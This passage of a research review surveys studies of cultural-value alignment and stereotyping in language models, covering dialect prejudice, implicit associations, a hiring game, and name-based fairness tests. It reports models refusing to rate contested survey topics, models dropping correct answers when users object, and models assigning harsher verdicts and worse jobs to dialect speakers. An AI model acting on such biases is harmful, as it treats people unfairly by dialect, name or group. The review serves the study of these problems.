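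The gains were largest where countries differ in well-known ways. All four models adjusted well on religion, and Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries that gained most. Trust in institutions was much harder to forecast. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little, and Qwen's forecasts for them were worse than its default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle broad contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries, which would also help explain the result for Finland. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did not forecast their own regions better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

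Forecasting a country's survey answers and adapting to a user from that country are different tasks. The correct forecast is whatever the survey found. A user who mentions being from Jordan has not asked what Jordanians think, and may disagree with most of them. If 70% of people in a country say that divorce is never justified, "never" is a good forecast of what a person there would say, but a model that assumed every user from that country held this view would be wrong about three in ten of them. A low score in the "user's country" row is therefore not necessarily a fault, because the model may have given the user its usual answer, which some users would want.

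### Retraining a model

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, and someone has to write a suitable prompt every time. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. Tao and colleagues considered fine-tuning too expensive for most people, but newer methods have made it cheap for small models. Czolgowski and Iyasele used one of these methods, LoRA, which freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small set of additional ones.

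Researchers first described 63 types of people by country, sex, age and education, and measured how much each model's answers differed from those of real respondents of each type. They then trained the models on the five types with the worst match, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For the Polish model, Bielik, this reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five types.

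Before the training, the five types Bielik matched worst were older Americans. Afterwards, the worst-matched types were all older Chinese people. This change alone proves little, because other types would become the worst-matched once those five improved. But Czolgowski and Iyasele also broke the results down by country, and concluded that the training had moved the bias instead of removing it. Anyone who retrains a model for one population therefore needs to measure the effect on others too.

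### Should a model match a country's average?

All these corrections are judged successful if they bring a model's answers closer to a country's. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether greater closeness is a success, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* is neutral on whether answers should change with the language of the question.

One argument for matching is that an uncorrected model's defaults already resemble somebody's values, and people in Jordan had no say in whose. Tao and colleagues are concerned that people who write with a model's help may send emails and posts that express more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than they feel. This could misrepresent them to the people they work with and, over many users and years, change the culture itself. Wightman and colleagues raise a similar concern about class. A widely used tool that agrees more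 with educated and well-off people may reinforce the values of those who already have the most influence.

The main argument against matching a model to a country's average opinion is that the average leaves out everyone who disagrees with it. A model that matched Turkish opinion would rate homosexuality 2 out of 10 when talking to a gay user in Istanbul, who may have turned to a chatbot because family and neighbours hold that view. Wightman and colleagues warn that a majority profile ignores minority views, and that finer categories may not solve the problem, since people can share an outlook without sharing an age, income or religion. Official restrictions can also affect which opinions surveys record. The World Values Survey did not ask about homosexuality in Egypt, so there is no Egyptian average for a model to match.

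Others would prefer a model to answer the same question the same way everywhere, so that users know what to expect. Current models do not do this either. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that their answers change with the language of the prompt, but mostly without moving closer to the values of that language's speakers.

Rystrøm and colleagues favour models that match the whole spread of opinion in a population. Some Danes oppose abortion, for instance, and a model that matched Danish opinion would express their view in proportion to their numbers. This is useful to a user who asks what Danes think, or to a researcher who simulates a poll. It is less useful to someone who asks for advice, because a model that picked its answers at random from Danish opinion could give two people with the same problem opposite recommendations. Under the standard of adaptation, a model should give more weight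 to what users say about their own beliefs than to the country they come from.

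## How far survey tests of cultural values can be trusted

Comparing a model's cultural values with a country's makes sense only if the model answers surveys about as consistently as people do. Models often do not, so their exact scores are unreliable, but the finding that they lean broadly toward Western values has been more reliable.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan and colleagues tested their three assumptions on five of the strongest models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test stability, they changed only the format of 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from different countries had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.114. The format changes often moved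 a model's answers by more than that.

Researchers also tested the models' preferences indirectly, by having them rate pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating greatly changed their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, but barely changed their preferences about hierarchy. The stability of the results therefore depends on the topic as well as the format.

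The test of extrapolation used six scales that the psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures. The models answered Hofstede's survey as if they were people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped countries with similar scores. Groups based on only one or two scales matched those based on all six little better than chance. The same happened with real people's answers, so the warning applies to any short survey, whether people or models take it.

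To test steerability, each model answered the 180 questions as a person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt with sample answers cut this to 1.94 times. On average, then, a country's answers were closer to those of another country than to those of a model answering as one of its citizens. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to lie close together. Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting can bring a model closer to a country's answers, but a large gap can remain.

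Khan and colleagues also showed that a survey's result can depend on whether it offers a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when Khan and colleagues gave it a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that every time, so all 11 countries came out equal.

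### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad put the cultural map's ten questions to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when it is asked a question ten times in the same words with different random seeds, the numbers that start off the random choices in its output. σ_prompt is how much they vary across 30 instructions, which combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". σ_culture is the spread between the different models' average answers.

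Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Asked ten times with the same wording, it answers 4 five times and 6 five times, so σ_seed is 1. Across the 30 instructions, it answers 3 half the time and 7 the other half, so σ_prompt is 2. The four models tested have average answers of 5, 5, 9 and 9, so σ_culture is 2. The ratio is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

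The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs where it could be calculated, and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. Questions about abortion and national goals were the noisiest. Replacing the neutral instruction with a friendly or blunt one also moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o's default answers lay from the average country in Tao and colleagues' test. The same change moved another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by only 0.1.

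Nine of the 12 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and are far smaller than the leading commercial assistants. The three commercial models had a median ratio of 0.46, compared with 1.05 for the rest. However, the commercial figures are probably too low, because companies limit outsiders' ability to control or measure randomness. Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed, so the study recorded no random variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even so, Claude's rating of homosexuality under the first instruction differed from its rating under 25 of the other 29 instructions. Larger models don't always do better, since GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six questions and GPT-4o-mini on two.

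Refusals cause a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, never answered the question about national pride. Recording these refusals as zero variation would make the models look perfectly consistent. Nguyen and Ahmad treated them as missing data, which left both models without a position on the map. Safety training discourages opinions on the contested subjects that best distinguish one culture from another, so the gaps are not random. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make the answers noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get an answer from AceGPT, that question became the noisiest of the ten. It dropped to sixth with the survey's own wording.

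A model can also match a population's average answers without reproducing how people's answers to different questions correlate. In human surveys, for example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether four small models reproduced such correlations. The average answers of one version of Mistral were about as close to Americans' as those of some Western countries are to each other. Yet the correlations between its answers were too strong, and their pattern differed from the American one far more than the patterns of any two of the human populations differed from each other. When the same model always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling, its average answers were further from Americans' than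 Iranians' are from Germans'.

### Why the broad tilt survives

The noise-to-signal ratio measures how well a test can tell models apart from each other, not how well it can tell them apart from people in Jordan, for example. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the models clearly shared a Western tilt. Nguyen and Ahmad's data are consistent with this. All ten models they could place, including Chinese models and the smallest ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map. The models split on the other axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side.

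That test used only English, but the tilt also appears in other languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models with American and Chinese participants, and all 20 answered more like the Americans. Using Chinese, assigning the model a Chinese identity or choosing a model made in China reduced the difference only slightly.

Rankings of models are also more stable than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 224 short scenarios with two defensible choices, built around the same two axes as the map. The models picked the secular or freedom-minded option about 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. Their rankings still agreed across roles, topics, languages and randomness settings more than chance would produce. Claude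 Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, though one mid-ranked model moved from 19th to 4th on one axis.

The ranking of models could partly reflect a tendency to pick the second option. Didenko and colleagues kept the order of options fixed in the main test, and the secular or freedom-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. Also, no people took the test, so it can show that one model is more secular than another but not which country either model resembles.

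### Open-ended answers and dilemmas

One response to these problems is to let models answer in their own words. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) had five models answer as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, using four formats: the standard options, the same options reversed, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and one that did not. GPT-4o then assigned the open answers to the survey's options, and its choices matched the researchers' about 96% of the time.

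One study concluded that models align better with a culture when they answer freely. On the World Values Survey questions, the evidence for this is weak. If format made no difference, each of the four formats would give the best match about 25% of the time. The standard format did so in about 20% of cases with prompts in the local language and 33% with English prompts. The test also used only ten questions, so a single answer changes a score by ten points. On Hofstede's survey, the open formats did better, and every statistically significant match with a country came from one of them. In Bengali, however, the open formats often produced negative correlations and little reasoning, perhaps because the models have seen much less Bengali text.

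Unconstrained answers can also be impossible to score. Between 5% and 7% of those for Germany and the United States took no position, often by calling faith or abortion a private matter. Kabir and colleagues suspect that these answers reflect the two societies' individualism. They may be right, but a model trained to avoid controversy would produce similar answers.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaces abstract survey questions with dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, it asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. It measures the probability that the model gives to each choice, which provides a result even when the model would have refused to answer. With direct survey questions, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% to 30% when the prompt described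 its assumed nationality in more detail. The dilemmas placed all three models even further toward secular and self-expression values than the direct questions had. The tilt is therefore not just a product of survey wording, although the models were small and a forced choice can create a preference where there is none.

Dang and colleagues gave both the survey and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam to check that the dilemmas measured the intended values. Survey answers were significantly related to choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten values. For the other four, the dilemmas may measure something else, or the sample may have been too small to show a link.

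### From survey answers to conversations

People ask chatbots whether to move back in with their parents or how to tell them about a divorce, so survey scores should be judged by whether they predict the advice chatbots give. Several researchers have compared different ways of measuring the same model's values, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction.

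In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open models rate possible responses to a situation, choose between them, and then write their own. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten large models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit requests for advice. They also gave 47 Americans the questionnaire and a sample of the dilemmas.

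| Measures compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and advice dilemmas, models | 0.32 | Huang and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and advice dilemmas, people | 0.41 | Huang and colleagues |

The agreement weakens as the task becomes more like a normal conversation. The figures for free text also depend on the software used to identify values in it. Didenko and colleagues point to an even lower result from the same project, a correlation of about 0.04 between the questionnaire and free text.

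The human figure in the last row shows that people's answers to abstract questions are also a poor guide to their choices. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found the same among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, whose questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in specific situations. A model may still have consistent values despite such a weak link, but a survey is an uncertain guide to its advice, and perhaps also to the advice that people in a given country would want.

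Economists can check people's answers by comparing what they say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. Researchers cannot check a model this way because it has no money to lose. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) therefore proposes questioning the model as an adviser to a household. Researchers can then test whether its advice changes with relevant facts but not with irrelevant details.

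Asking a model to describe its own conduct is no substitute for measuring it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with the measured behaviour (0.04). Asking about AI agents in general gave slightly better predictions (0.16), and the average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor (0.53).

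Better evidence would come from realistic conversations. Researchers could survey a group of models with many wordings, then have users from several countries ask the same models for help with family, faith or work. Raters who did not know the survey scores would record which values the advice favoured. If the surveys measure something real, a model that scores as more secular than another should give more secular advice when, for example, a parent writes about a child who has stopped praying. Huang and colleagues found that ten models from American and Chinese companies made almost identical choices in the study's dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99, so a survey could appear to predict one model's conduct only because all the models behave alike. To rule this out, a model's survey scores would have to predict its advice better than the average advice of the other models does.

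## Stereotypes in what the models write and infer

Asking a model directly about stereotypes is a weak guide to which ones it will repeat, just as surveys are a weak guide to the advice it gives. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that "women are bad at managing people", but when asked to assign two workshops to a married couple, it tended to give the wedding workshop to the wife and the management workshop to the husband. Post-training clearly reduces open agreement with stereotypes, while its effect on indirect tests depends on the cue. Models now often favour people with names typical of minorities when judging who is hireable, but they still rate people lower because of their dialect.

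### Judging people by how they write

The best-known evidence of covert bias concerns African American English. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of their *Nature* article, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method in which listeners hear two dialects and rate the speakers' personalities. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which they also tested because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

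The test covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the covert associations were more negative than any psychologists had recorded since 1933 in experiments on Americans' views of Black people.

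The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. Real cases involve far more evidence than one tweet, so these gaps show that dialect can affect a model's decisions but not how large the effect would be in practice.

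Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice, so poor understanding does not explain the result. To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked openly to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert adjectives barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may have differed in other ways, and only two of the 12 versions had received human feedback, so the experiment did not show whether later training would do better.

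### The dialect penalty in newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (early 2026), Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, such as whether the writer seemed educated. Every text had a standard English version and an African American English version with the same content. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the African American English versions minus the share for the standard English versions.

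| Judgement | Average gap, in percentage points | Models with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 14 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 11 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 9 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 9 of 19 |

The gap in hireability was negative for all 19 models, though not always significantly. The gaps in intelligence and self-discipline are harder to defend than the largest gap, in professional tone, because the two versions said the same thing. Some might defend the gap in tone as an accurate account of what employers expect in writing. Törnberg made the dialect texts by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, which may partly explain the size of the gaps. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more such features evoked stronger stereotypes, so a writer who uses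 only a few might face a smaller penalty.

Names had a very different effect. When Törnberg changed only the name in short biographies, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points. Inheritance and correction together would explain this contrast. Törnberg favours that explanation but did not compare the models with their base versions, so the role of training is still an inference.

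Recognising a group does not always lead models to treat it fairly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made their bias worse, even though the label named African Americans. Models may have learned in training to answer open questions about a group favourably, while a label on a text may only make its dialect easier to notice.

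In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of labels outside the United States. They paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German. Every model they tested linked the dialects to negative adjectives and made decisions that disadvantaged their speakers. German dialects indicate region more than race, so part of the penalty on African American English could come from a general preference for standard language. Hofmann and colleagues tested that explanation and concluded that it could not fully account for their results.

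Retraining can reduce the penalty, though the improvement may not carry over to a different task. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give the dialect version of each tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it rated the two versions side by side.

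### Word associations and what they measure

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for stereotypes beyond dialect. They started from GPT-4's near-perfect record on existing tests. For example, when a question did not give enough information to decide which of two people had done something wrong, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

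They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and had it write one of two names or group labels beside each. With the names Julia and Ben, and equal numbers of words about home and work, the score is:

bias = share of home words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

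If Julia gets 3 of 7 home words and Ben gets 6 of 7 work words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means a complete reversal.

Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, showed bias, on average, on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Race produced the highest scores. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". In decision tests on the same stereotypes, a model wrote profiles of two people and then gave each a role. The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21, for instance by recommending a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. They tended, however, to favour gay candidates.

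For GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This link may be weaker in ordinary use, because the decisions had the same content as the word lists and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have kept its second answer consistent with its first.

The models were also less biased when they judged one person at a time. GPT-4 approved of a female student studying science almost as readily as one studying humanities. As in the résumé rankings of Cyberey and colleagues, a small difference in scores can greatly change who gets chosen. Bai and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences between pairs of answers may also strengthen bias in comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues also found larger dialect gaps when models rated two tweets together, which matters for employers who ask a model to rank a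 shortlist.

The strongest racial result has a further complication, because "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which makes the effect of post-training much easier to isolate than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Post-training cut the model's agreement with openly stated racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in word association tasks, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the post-trained model's figure was 38.5%, a tilt in the opposite direction.

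Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. In the association task, the post-trained version processed "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the base version represented both the colour and racial meanings. When the researchers inserted internal activity from a sentence clearly about race, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They concluded that the model's safety training takes effect only when the model processes the input as being about race.

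The experiment supports that account, but it also means some of the measured "racism" could be an association between dark colours and unpleasant things. A high score with colour words is therefore poor evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant. This objection applies less to the decision tests of Bai and colleagues, because those tests described people.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test on newer models, using the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They ran the test with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

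| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations persisted in models from 2025, but reasoning removed more than two thirds of the measured bias in two of the four model families, Claude and OpenAI's. The evidence is stronger for Claude, because the OpenAI comparison used different models with and without reasoning. Reasoning had the largest effect on the link between race and guilt and almost none on skin tone, where words like "dark" have other meanings.

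Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it seems to work specifically on recognisable social stereotypes, perhaps by giving the model a chance to apply what it learned in post-training. Reasoning does not remove all bias, since GPT-5, a reasoning model, was among those that penalised dialect in Törnberg's test.

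### What the stereotypes contain

Tests that score a group from bad to good can miss much of a stereotype's content. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by two qualities, warmth and competence. In *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) asked four models, including ChatGPT 4.5, what characteristics they associated with 87 social categories, such as genders, races and occupations. They grouped the answers by meaning and found 14 themes, including ability, morality, health, family, appearance, status and geography. The same themes appear in human stereotypes, though not equally often. The listed traits also predicted the content of the models' stories about the same groups, which suggests they weren't just a product of how the question was asked.

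In Törnberg's experiment with names, models favored the same group on some traits and disfavored it on others. Of the 19 models, 17 were more likely to call people with Asian names intelligent, but 18 were less likely to call them confident and 17 were less likely to describe them as leaders. Hispanic names also raised ratings of intelligence, but they made models more likely to guess that the person was poor. The average effect across all these traits could be near zero even if a model screening applicants for management jobs rated Asian applicants lower.

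Most of these gaps were between 2 and 4 percentage points, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The striking agreement between models amounts to fewer than 19 independent results, because eight of the models came from OpenAI and developers train their models on much of the same web text.

Stereotypes also appear when models invent people. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined characters created by 12 models for links between identity, such as gender or ethnicity, and attributes such as education, occupation and social class. GPT-4o had the lowest average bias and the newer GPT-5 had one of the highest, so post-training has not produced steady progress on this task. Chatbots that play a person from a particular background have a similar problem and represent some groups poorly, according to Penn State's *Chatbots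 overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven grammatical features of African American English in text by three small models imitating the dialect. The models generally used these features less than real speakers do, but still associated African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing.

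### Whether readers adopt the stereotypes

All these experiments measure what models produce, not whether people who read the output come to believe it. An experiment reported in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Participants showed little bias when they chose between job candidates without AI recommendations, but when an AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed about 90% of them.

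People can follow a recommendation without accepting the stereotype behind it. The participants may have trusted the system to know more than they did, or wanted to save effort. They might have chosen fairly again once the recommendations stopped. To measure belief, researchers could give some people stereotyped stories and others neutral versions, then ask both groups days later, with no AI present, what they think of the people portrayed. If the groups' answers differed, that would show the stories had affected what readers believed.

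### Stereotypes learned from experience

A model can also form a stereotype about a group that does not exist. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a hiring game from psychology. The paper, by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, appeared at a machine learning conference in July 2026. In the game, the model plays a consultant in the fictional Toma City, which has four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is shown a job opening and one applicant from each group, recommends one applicant, and is told whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns one point. The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model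 is not told this.

Suppose the model's first choice for doctor is an Aima, who happens to fail. For the next opening of that type it tries a Tufa, who succeeds, as nine in ten applicants from any group would. The model then keeps hiring Tufas. After ten Tufa hires, their record might be nine successes out of ten, while the Aima record is still one failure out of one, because the model never hires the other Aimas who could correct its first impression. The mistake doesn't lower the model's score, since Aima doctors would have done no better than the Tufas it hired. Segregation can also begin without a failure, if the model's first choice succeeds and it never tries anyone else.

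Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average of *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each of the four job types. A group spread evenly over all four has an *H* of 2, which gives an index of 0. The index is 1 if every group is split equally between two types, and 2 if each is confined to one. Forty hires will rarely divide evenly, so even random choices score slightly above 0.

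People who played the original game scored 0.84. The models' average was about 65% higher, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that newer models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models infer more from each past result. This helps in mathematics, where a few examples can reveal a rule, but the early results in this game were due to chance.

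The habit also kept the models from finding real differences between groups. In another version, each group had a 90% success rate at its best type of job and 75% at its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not improve their accuracy.

Telling the models to be fair had a limited effect, but offering them a bonus for variety worked far better. The bonus for each hire was 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* was the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. After nine Tufa doctors and one Aima doctor, another Tufa would earn a bonus of 0.1 and another Aima 0.5, which rewards trying an Aima again despite the earlier failure. Almost all the models then segregated less than random choice would, and less than people offered the same bonus,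 though Gemini remained biased.

The bonus rewards the same outcome that the index measures, so its success shows that models respond more to a precise incentive than to a general appeal. It did not reduce the number of successful hires in this game because the groups were equally able. Wu and colleagues note that enforcing variety can reduce that number when success rates differ between groups, for instance because of education.

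Real employers also know more about applicants than which group they belong to. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Employers also wait months to learn whether a hire has worked out, while the models got an answer after every choice. The game therefore probably exaggerates how fast a résumé screener would form such a bias, though a screener that kept a record of past hires could still conclude too much from a few of them.

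Ordinary audits could miss a bias that favours different groups each time. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated workplaces staffed by AI agents that had numbers instead of names and an 80% chance of success at every task. Within a single run, the agents came to regard particular colleagues as suited to particular jobs. The pattern almost disappeared when averaged over all the runs, because each run had settled on different pairings. Role stereotyping averaged about 0.9 on the study's index when an AI boss assigned the tasks, compared with 0.7 when they were assigned at random. These were opinions about individuals, so they resemble reputations more than group stereotypes. But the same averaging would hide bias in a screener that excluded Aimas at one company and Tufas at another.

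## Whether chatbots treat users differently

A chatbot can answer users differently depending on who they seem to be, whereas most of the tests so far have a model judge or describe somebody else. In OpenAI's tests, changing only the user's name has rarely produced a stereotyped difference. Users' statements about their education, English or disability have had much larger effects, though that evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

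### How a chatbot learns who is asking

Users sometimes mention that they are autistic or sixteen years old, or paste in a résumé with a name at the top. Some chatbots keep such details. ChatGPT's Memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations, most often the user's name, and its Custom Instructions setting lets users write a profile of themselves. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

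Models can also guess a user's demographic group from dialect, the language of a question or the subject of a conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. Each simulated user either stated an age, gender, race or social class or gave no such information, then asked for six rounds of advice on topics such as food and hobbies. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers tested what the model had inferred with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's internal activity.

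When users didn't state their race but discussed stereotypically Asian topics, such as a love of miso soup, the probe classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time in Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so direct questions are a poor way to check for these assumptions. The assumptions were more likely to show up in indirect requests. For example, after one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

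Models sometimes guessed a user's identity wrong even after the user had stated it. For example, when a man talked about clothing design, a model could come to represent him as a woman. In conversations like this, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. A model may not use the information a probe finds inside it, but Gemma's answers also mentioned the wrong gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the genders involved.

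Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct these mistakes by pushing the model's internal activity toward the identity the user had stated. When the user had not stated one, pushing it toward "no information" made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.

### When only the name changes

Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, describe their study as the first large-scale fairness evaluation to use real chats. It examines what they call first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. They sorted 1.1 million English requests from paying ChatGPT users into 66 common tasks, from debugging code to writing a story. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. They then had six OpenAI models answer these messages again, giving the users names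 typical of women or men and of four racial groups.

A second model, GPT-4o, compared the answers in pairs. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers did not tell it which answer had gone to whom, because when it had this information in early trials, it labelled almost any difference as harmful, even when they swapped the genders. They also showed it each pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever answer comes first.

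Random variation could still look like bias. One real request was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would consist of education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter would be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

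net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

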